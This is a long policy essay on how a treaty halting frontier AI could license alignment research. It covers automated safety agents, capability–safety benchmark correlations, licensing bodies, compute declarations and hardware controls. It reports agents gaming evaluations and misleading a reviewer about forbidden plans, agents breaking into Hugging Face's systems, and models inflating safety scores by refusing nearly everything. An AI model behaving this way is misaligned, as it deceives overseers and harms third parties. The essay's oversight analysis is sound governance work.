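They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety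 benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score was zero or less, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test. Another copy of Claude read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

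The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also improved behaviour on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

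For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is more telling that agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

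In another experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this kind of audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's wider behaviour improved.

These results make automated alignment research look worth exempting, but they do not establish its net effect. Chen and colleagues checked general capability using tests of knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. That rule protects the model's usefulness, but it would have passed a method that greatly improved the model's mathematics. A treaty needs to guard against such gains,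 and adding an upper limit to the same tests would do that.

The agents are harder to assess than the models they train because they mostly relied on general-purpose techniques. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and works for many other goals. An operator could replace the deception benchmarks with mathematics problems and use the same agents to improve capability. Chen and colleagues did not test how well this would work.

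Limits on training would not catch such a switch. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an H200 performs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour, roughly 1/5,000 of the level at which their draft requires a report. Small experiments can also matter a great deal for capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s.

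A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The figure includes only the cheating the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation.

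Even honest agents could mislead a certifying body. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. An automated programme could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust a model they should not. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such work, since they chose failures that benchmarks can already measure. Agents with a fixed, testable target are therefore much easier to license than agents asked to decide whether a new model is safe.

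### Whether anyone can measure safety apart from capability

A net-effect test is useful only if safety scores measure something other than capability. Ren and colleagues examined this in 2024, on models that are now old. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 capability benchmarks, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component (PC₁). If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row for each model, then:

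capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 0.4 as low.

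| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervision | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
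| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Benchmarks that test behaviour often gave different results from those that test knowledge, though the researchers warn against assuming this without measuring it.

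"Safetywashing" concludes from the GPQA and QuALITY results that much research on scalable oversight is relabeled capability research. The correlations between scores on these benchmarks and general capabilities don't fully support that conclusion. Hard questions are a natural way to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, and the relevant measure is how much the method helps the judge, which the strong model's own score doesn't show.

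More generally, these correlations are difficult to use for licensing because they describe differences between existing models, while a licence depends on what one project would change. A method could improve truthfulness without affecting capability, even though the two usually rise together. A negative correlation is not reassuring in itself either, since a model can appear safe on WMDP by knowing very little biology.

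Comparing the same model before and after the work would avoid much of this. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a convention would last, because researchers have ignored similar ones when a benchmark became popular. A certifying body would be better able than a research community to enforce the convention, because it could refuse the licence.

Later studies support the warning about capability and add other warnings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to other scores in the same safety category. Models with higher capability scores tended to have lower scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns appeared both in models released before October 2024 and in those released after.

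Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often disagree about which models are safer. For refusal and bias, many correlations were near zero or negative. This disagreement may partly reflect how broad the concepts are, and it does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, but it would let an applicant choose a favourable one. Benchmarks that used the same kind of scoring tended to agree more than those with the same safety label.

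A single safety score would hide differences between aspects of safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate what the questions had in common. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well on two of the main refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A researcher could therefore raise a model's apparent safety by making it refuse almost everything.

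The way a benchmark calculates its score can cause the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's main measure, better than five of the 21 models with valid results. Scores on that measure had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the correlation was only 0.16 when Wang and colleagues instead counted how often a model correctly recognised harmless records. An earlier estimate of the second correlation, from nine models, was 0.85, so a certifying body should be suspicious of correlations from a handful of models.

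### What an application could measure

Taken together, these studies suggest that a certifying body should choose the measurements itself. For a project that trains models, it could require:

- results for safety and general capability from the same starting model, alongside a control model that received an equal amount of ordinary training;
- several benchmarks for the failure in question, including one that the applicants have not seen;
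- a test of whether the model still answers harmless requests, and the score that a program would get by always giving the same answer;
- the capability gain at two or more model sizes.

The whole confidence interval for the capability result should fall below the ceiling c. If applicants only had to show no statistically significant gain, they could pass by running a test too small to detect one.

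Officials could define the ceiling by how much a new method reduces the computation needed for training. Let G be the computation that ordinary training needs to reach a certain capability, divided by the computation that the new method needs. If G is 1.2, the new method needs 10 units of computation where ordinary training needs 12. At the rate of algorithmic improvement that Scher and colleagues use, this equals about two months of normal progress. It would be more productive for negotiators to debate whether two months is too much than to debate what "dramatically" means.

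Testing at several sizes matters because a gain may change with scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important algorithmic advances gave different benefits in small and large training runs. A pilot on a small model is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of what will happen on a large one. The certifying body could license the pilot first and permit each larger run only if the previous result stayed below the ceiling.

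Applicants should also commit to their plan before they see the results, which makes it harder to present an accidental capability gain as the intended safety result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists advance registration of research plans as a possible check. In a similar setup that Chen and colleagues tried, agents could not change a method's description after its score came in, and a monitor compared the description with the code.

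A body certifying AI agents would need to know what the agents could do if someone gave them a different goal. It could give them a fixed time to improve a small, old model's score on a capability benchmark, then compare their progress with that of human researchers. That trial would itself be capability research, and a successful one might produce a method worth hiding, so inspectors would have to run the trial themselves and keep the methods confidential.

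## Who grants the licence

A licensing authority has to order these tests, judge the results and sometimes refuse an application. Choosing that authority is difficult because most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so the states with the most influence over licensing would often be judging their own companies or their rival's. A state might approve a weak application from a company it wants to help, or refuse a good one to hold a competitor back. National bodies could grant licences alone or under some international check, or one international body could grant them all.

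Suppose an alignment group at an American company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP to test a method that might make models less deceptive. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, this run needs approval, and the method is not yet on the list of approved techniques. The table shows what would happen to the group's application under the MIRI draft (middle column) and under two simple designs for comparison.

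| | National body alone | MIRI's international body | National licence with an international veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The group applies to its own government | The group's government reports the run to the technical body | The group applies to its own government, which forwards the plan |
| Decision | National officials | The technical body, then inspectors from both the United States and China | National officials, unless the international body objects |
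| Appeal | A domestic court | None for the group itself | A domestic court against a refusal, a joint panel against an objection |
| Renewal | The same officials | A new approval for each run | National officials, after a report from a new evaluator |
| Revocation | The same officials | The technical body orders a pause, which either state can veto | Either level can suspend the work |
| Easiest way to favour one's own laboratory | Approve a weak application | Veto a pause | Choose a friendly evaluator |
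| Easiest way to block a rival's | No direct way | Withhold an inspector's signature | Object to every large project |

### National bodies acting alone

Article IX(1) of the MIRI draft requires each state to have a domestic agency for restricted research. Its officials would keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, explain the restrictions to them, and penalise anyone who breaks the rules. The draft does not let this agency grant exemptions, but a national licensing system could easily build on the agency because its officials would already know the laboratories.

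This would make one agency responsible for advice, licensing and punishment. The agency also has to set up secure channels for researchers to report restricted methods they discover by accident. A group that accidentally made a capability advance would be reporting it to the people who could fine it and cancel its licence, which is a good reason to keep quiet. Separating the licensing office from the enforcement office would help a little.

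National licensing keeps the group's method from foreign governments and lets the group challenge a refusal in court, at least in countries where courts are willing to overrule officials on national security. But no other state checks the approvals, and officials who think a company is vital to their country's security will find it easy to believe that its project is about safety. Governments that issue their own permits for scientific whaling have similarly been accused of accepting claims of a research purpose too easily.

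A national body cannot directly stop a rival state's laboratory, but it can respond to a lax licence abroad by granting a lax one at home. The agreement could unravel this way without either state openly breaking it.

### One international body

In the MIRI draft, the technical body answers to the Executive Council of the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and adopts the budget, which its members fund. It makes these decisions by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. This protects the technical body fairly well from pressure by one of the two states, but the body can do little when they disagree. If they could not agree on a new Director-General, the post might stay empty.

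The American group would probably start by asking how its work is classified. Under Article VIII(5), the technical body's Research Controls division answers such questions. Every member state has a representative in the division, so British or Indian officials would take part in answering. The article has no rule for settling disagreements among the representatives, and the United States or China could veto a change to the categories.

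The American government would then report the run, and the technical body would have to add the new method to its approved list. Finally, Article IV(2)(b) requires written approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes. The article does not limit the inspectors to checking the code against the approved list or require them to explain a refusal. An inspector from either country could therefore stop the other country's project for reasons unrelated to its risks.

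The threat of retaliation might restrain both states, but retaliating means blocking more safety research, which delays the end of the halt for everyone. The threat also works badly if one country has many more projects than the other, and it does not protect a third country, which has no inspector of its own. A laboratory in Britain would have to satisfy both powers and let both see its plans, because Article X requires the technical body to pass all its information to them unfiltered.

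None of these articles lets the group appeal. The draft commits states to a process for resolving disputes, so the group would have to persuade its government to take up the case. The draft's rules for challenge inspections (visits to suspected secret sites) offer a better model. The state demanding the inspection and the state being inspected must both accept the team's members, whom they choose with the help of lists of approved inspectors. Panels drawn from a similar list of scientists could hear appeals against refusals.

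Revocation has a more serious flaw, because the veto in Article III, read literally, lets the United States keep its own company's run going after the technical body has ordered a pause. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend that. Negotiators could fix this by letting either state use the veto to stop a run but not to keep one going.

Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, but they want to limit how many parties must agree to a change. Licensing gives them another reason to limit the number of vetoes. Suppose each member would refuse one sound application in five, independently of the others. Then 0.8² = 64% of sound applications would succeed with two members, but only 0.8⁵ = 33% with five. More vetoes would also stop more unsafe projects. If each member would wrongly accept one unsafe application in five, two members would let through 4% and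 five about 0.03%. Real members would read the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller than in this example, though a single member could still block an application out of rivalry.

Other proposals for an international authority are less detailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several, including Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and finds them all at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The IAEA is an awkward model for a body with sole authority over licences, because it inspects nuclear sites but national regulators license them. Belfield's plan also includes domestic regulation based on compute, so it is closer to a mixed system.

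### National licences with an international check

An international body could check national licensing in two ways. It could accredit the national licensing office, which would mean examining the office's staff and procedures, reviewing a sample of its decisions, and suspending the office if those decisions were poor. Or it could receive every proposed licence and have until a fixed date to object.

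Accreditation protects the applicant's secrets better and takes less work. But a single biased licence can look reasonable, so the international body would notice favouritism only after several. It would also hesitate to punish the American office by suspending it, because that would stop every licensed project in the United States, including the honest ones.

A veto over single licences can stop a bad project before it starts, but it would again let a hostile inspector block legitimate work. Blocking would be harder if the objector had to name a specific risk and could be overruled by a panel that both states accept. It would be sensible to divide licensing by the size and novelty of the project. Accredited national offices could license small projects and routine evaluations on their own, while any project that exceeds the main cap, or trains a large model by a new method, would also have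 to pass the international review.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a colleague, is the closest published scheme. It proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers must accept outside audits. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, with partial or full access to its internals. Accredited private bodies could audit the developer's security and management, including whether it has a safety culture. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, an international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too.

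This reverses the MIRI approach, since developers can continue until the network stops them. Alignment researchers would need an exemption only once a pause began. The institutes could judge well which projects should go on, because they would already know the models. But an institute that had just declared a model too dangerous might be reluctant to license anyone to train it further, even for a good reason.

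If any one institute in the network could impose a pause, a state could use its institute against a foreign competitor, but if all of them had to agree, each state could shield its own companies. A majority rule would reduce both dangers if the main evaluation were done by an institute from a country that hosts neither the developer nor its chief rival. This would require several countries to have institutes capable of these evaluations.

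### Who could do the work now

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models. They have experience that a new licensing office would lack, but their governments created them without the power to forbid a training run. Both also belong to departments that promote their country's technology industry, so a minister who wanted a favourable decision could easily press officials for one.

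The other candidates are private evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give some of them a permanent place inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began receiving this access in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who are skilled at testing frontier models and independent of the company, which rules out holding its shares.

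Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the METR team has six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he argues, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The count comes from an outsider, but his point holds even if the team is twice as big. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, but those inspectors have a large agency behind them and watch a plant whose design changes slowly. A licensing team would have to judge new methods, often with no settled way to test them.

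Accenture has the staff but also a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation directly and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a partnership to protect. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which removes the conflict but limits how much work they can do.

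OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors of AI models on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's promise.

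Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on the company's goodwill cannot settle such a dispute. A certifying body would need a legal right to interview staff, who would need legal protection when they answered.

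Apollo Research argues convincingly that outsiders must be present while the work is going on. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument applies even more strongly to licensing, because many licensed alignment projects would never release a model. A licensing body that examined only the application and the final result would miss most of what could go wrong in between.

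Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also offers a method that would suit a certifying body, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A licence applicant could claim, for example, that its method raises capability by less than the permitted ceiling at two model sizes. The evaluators would then look for a test on which the claim fails. Apollo warns that the exercise may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A licensing law could at least solve the last problem by making approval depend on the findings.

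### California's register of auditors

California has gone further than most governments in regulating AI evaluators. AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

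Several of the rules in AB 1405 would be useful in a licensing system:

- Auditors may not assess their own work, or a company with which they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not assign someone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had.
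- The state must give an auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before removing it from the register.

Under this law, reasonable payment for an audit is not a conflict of interest. If the law applied to Accenture's work for Anthropic, the fee would be acceptable, and the dispute would be over whether the joint business group is a conflict.

The law is weaker on which jobs auditors can take after an audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. AI companies can offer far more than a nonprofit or a government office, so an examiner may well hope to join the company whose licence she is reviewing. A certifying body should restore the 12-month ban.

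Registration is also weak evidence of competence. Auditors supply their own descriptions, certifications and procedures, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. An accrediting body would have to test whether auditors can find problems, perhaps by giving them a model with a hidden fault. That would cost much more than keeping a list, and even the list is not cheap. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the responsible agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

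California will collect registration fees in a dedicated fund, and a licensing system could pay for audits the same way. Applicants would pay into a common fund, and the certifying body would choose and pay the evaluator. Applicants would still bear the cost but could no longer pick a lenient evaluator or threaten to take their business elsewhere. Large companies can afford fees more easily than university groups, so fees should rise with the size of the project.

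### Whether frontier laboratories should judge their own exemptions

Frontier companies can reasonably reply that hardly anyone else understands the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large compute budget. A certifying body that excluded all of these people would have trouble predicting how a new training method behaves at scale. Anthropic invites outside evaluators in and says it aims to close the gap between their understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, so it accepts that the gap exists.

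AI companies and their researchers have a clear conflict of interest, so they should not have the final say on whether their own work qualifies for an exemption. During a halt, a safety exemption might be a company's only legal way to keep its training team together and its best chips busy, which would give it a strong reason to describe its work as safety research. Even honest researchers who have spent a year on a method tend to overrate its benefits and see its risks as manageable.

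These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because judging a project takes different skills from running one. An outside evaluator can compare a model with a control, check the result against a ceiling and look for signs of cheating without knowing how to build a frontier model. Laboratories' expertise matters most for forecasts, such as whether a harmless gain in a small model will grow in a large one. The certifying body could require the applicant's staff to submit a written forecast with reasons, and have others make the decision. It could then compare the forecasts with the results and give less weight to forecasts from laboratories that kept underestimating their capability gains.

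Experts from a competing company could also review an application, but they would learn a rival's methods and might benefit from a refusal. Former employees are a better source of examiners. Scher and colleagues recognise that a strict halt would leave many frontier researchers without their usual work, and point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. Hiring researchers as licence examiners would serve the same purpose and fill the certifying body's largest gap. A rule like California's would stop them from reviewing projects they had recently worked on, but with only a few hundred people to draw on, the body would need them to review other projects.

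## Declared compute and access to models

After a certifying body approves a project, inspectors still have to check that its chips do only the work described in the application. They would compare activity in the data centre with the project's declared compute, meaning the chips, FLOP and workloads it reported in advance. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already describes most of the steps, but for medium-sized training runs in general rather than for safety research.

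### Estimating the size of a run

An applicant can estimate the size of a run with the usual rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of them to process each token, and only these active parameters add to the arithmetic. Consider two alignment projects that retrain models older than the agreement:

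| | Smaller project | Larger project |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Training computation | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Status under the MIRI draft | Below the level for monitoring | Above the ban on post-training |
| Time at the speed of 16 H100s | about 2 days | about 88 days |

The smaller group could start without notifying anyone, as long as its method is not restricted research. The larger project exceeds the ban's compute threshold by a fifth, so it needs an exemption. If it cut its training data to 16 billion tokens, the run would take 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP and need only the ordinary approval.

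The group could also split the work into two runs of 10 billion tokens, at 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. The draft applies its thresholds to single runs and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A licence should therefore limit the total training a model receives under it.

Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate because the model first generates many answers and then trains on some of them. Generation takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the smaller group generated 100 billion tokens to find 10 billion worth training on, generation would add 10^22 FLOP and bring the total to 1.3 × 10^22, which is above the level for monitoring. The draft treats reinforcement learning as training but does not make clear whether generation counts, so an application should state both figures. Using low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the declared compute,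 because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Even a small run may need a declared facility because of its memory use. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. Common methods for retraining a whole model need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, since the chips must hold the weights, the latest corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A model with 50 billion parameters therefore needs about 800 GB plus some working space, which may just fit within the limit.

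However, memory depends on all the parameters, including the inactive ones. Suppose the smaller group's 50 billion active parameters belong to a model with 1 trillion in total. The run still takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, but it now needs about 16,000 GB of memory, more than twelve times the limit. The weights alone take up 2,000 GB at the usual two bytes each, so a researcher who only wants to query the model would also need a declared facility. She could store the weights at lower precision, or freeze most of them and train a small addition, but either choice might change the result she wants to measure.

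For a group like this, an exemption from the FLOP limits is useless without a place in a monitored data centre. Moving to one might be only a modest inconvenience, since Scher and colleagues expect owners of small clusters to put their chips in larger facilities and work with them remotely, the way cloud customers already work.

### Holding the project to its declaration

For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the applicant's government files all the training code and data, along with the FLOP estimate. Officials of the treaty's technical body then read the data under supervision, on site or through a secure connection, while a log records what they open. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. These precautions suit safety research well because its data can be hazardous. For example, a project that teaches a model to refuse questions about biological weapons needs a collection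 of such questions.

Inspectors next compare the code with the list of approved techniques. The run can begin if both the American and the Chinese inspectors sign. From then on, the operator has to account for the facility's chips. Article VII allows on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, as well as the operator's declarations.

At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 256 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a week. If the larger project has the chips for a week and its run uses 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP is unaccounted for, enough for ten runs the size of the smaller project's. The chips may just have been idle or run slowly, and power readings would help to show which.

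Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, saw no technological obstacle to monitoring at the data-centre level. They gave monitoring by software or by mechanisms inside the chips their lowest rating, which is for tools that lack a working prototype. Early licences would therefore have to rely mostly on people, cameras and electricity meters.

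During training, the project saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Officials can test a checkpoint for worrying abilities before the run is over. They can also check whether the declaration is true by starting from one checkpoint, applying the declared code and data, and seeing whether they arrive at the next. The match will not be perfect, because chips introduce small rounding differences, so the rules must specify how large a difference is acceptable.

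According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a declaration needs two properties. It must be faithful, which means that the declared work really produces the claimed result. It must also be unique, which means that nobody could feasibly have produced a faithful declaration without doing that work. Inspectors can test faithfulness by rerunning a random sample. If a developer has falsified a share f of the training segments and inspectors rerun n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

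1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and 5% are false. Rerunning 20 segments chosen at random gives a 64% chance of finding a false one, and rerunning 60 gives a 95% chance, using about 6% of the original training compute. If only one segment is false, 60 reruns have a 6% chance of finding it. A developer might also join segments from different training runs and present them as one run, so that each segment passes when inspectors test it alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends detecting this with tests that take little compute and are run on every segment.

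Whoever reruns the declared computation needs its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declaration was correct. It warns that in some futures this code would be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. An alignment group that plans to publish its method has less need for secrecy. But if the group works on a company's unreleased model, the rerun also requires the model's weights, which the company may refuse to share.

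The MIRI draft has no rule for disposing of the new model that the run produces. The technical body can demand a copy and test it, but the developer may keep the original. The draft is much stricter about hardware. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

A licence should specify, before training starts, what will happen to each model afterwards. Deletion is the obvious choice for a large model trained to deceive, but it prevents other researchers from checking the result. Sealed storage at the facility would preserve the evidence, but the facility would have to guard a dangerous model. The licence should also cover the group's records, because a developer can train another model on a large collection of a model's answers. A sensible rule would be to delete failed versions after a fixed period, seal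 those that support a published claim, and release a model only after a separate decision.

### A new method and the approved list

The larger group's method is too new to be on the list, so the inspectors have to reject it even if they think it is promising. The list does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the group can collect some evidence for its method from smaller runs, but not from a run of the size it wants to make.

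The problem could affect more research if "technique" is defined broadly. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes data curation and data generation, as well as training algorithms. If inspectors apply that definition to the list, a familiar algorithm with a new kind of training example would count as a new technique. Much alignment work fits this description. Most of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents invented to counter power seeking used preference optimisation, an established algorithm, so what was new was often another part of the method.

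Scher and colleagues treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence that somebody has done restricted research. That inference is reasonable when the rules forbid novel methods, but it would make an honest alignment group look like a violator as soon as it filed its code.

Negotiators could solve most of this with provisional entries. The group would submit a standard recipe from the approved list and mark every change to it. Inspectors would check that the rest of the code matched the list and then approve the changes for one project, on named models, up to a stated number of FLOP. When the licence expired, the technical body could add the method to the general list, keep it under supervision or prohibit it. Its decision would be guided by results from a large model, which it cannot obtain under the present draft.

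### Usage licences inside the chip

Engineers have proposed building part of the licence into the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls some simple but essential operation. A block permits the operation only while it has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip starts up. To obtain more:

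1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever has authority over the chip.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

Because the number is different each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

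A certifying body could use this design to cap a project's computation. It would grant enough operations for a run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, plus some margin, and the chips would stop when the group had used them up. But the blocks only count operations, so a group could use its whole allowance for capability research. Petrie also designed the system mainly to stop a well-funded private group from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A licensed project might have a few hundred, and physical tampering is much more practical at that scale.

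An earlier design, described in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), could examine the work itself. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. That processor could limit the FLOP in a training run, check which training methods the run used, or require a standard safety test during training. It could also encrypt the finished weights so that they work only on particular chips, which would make sealed storage much safer.

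In both designs several parties can share control of the keys. If five states held keys and any three could authorise a project, no single state could approve or block it. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could veto a project, as in the MIRI draft, but a refusal could now also stop a run halfway through. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always fall back on a permanent minimal rule, such as a limit on cluster size. This would protect owners from increasingly harsh rules, but it would not allow a large alignment run to go ahead.

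Hardware mechanisms for remote enforcement are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that they are "highly speculative" and "unproven". In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure versions were probably two to five years away, and that installing them would take more time. Until then, a certifying body can at most use chip licences to supplement inspection.

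### Who may use the model, and how

A researcher also needs a model to work on, which a licence under the MIRI draft would not provide. Article XIII protects models that belong to others, so a state gains access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. A company's safety team could therefore work on the company's best models, while a university group with an equally good project might have none. A certifying body could correct this by exempting a company only if it gives outside researchers access to its models.

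Access can mean four quite different things. A certifying body could set conditions for each along these lines:

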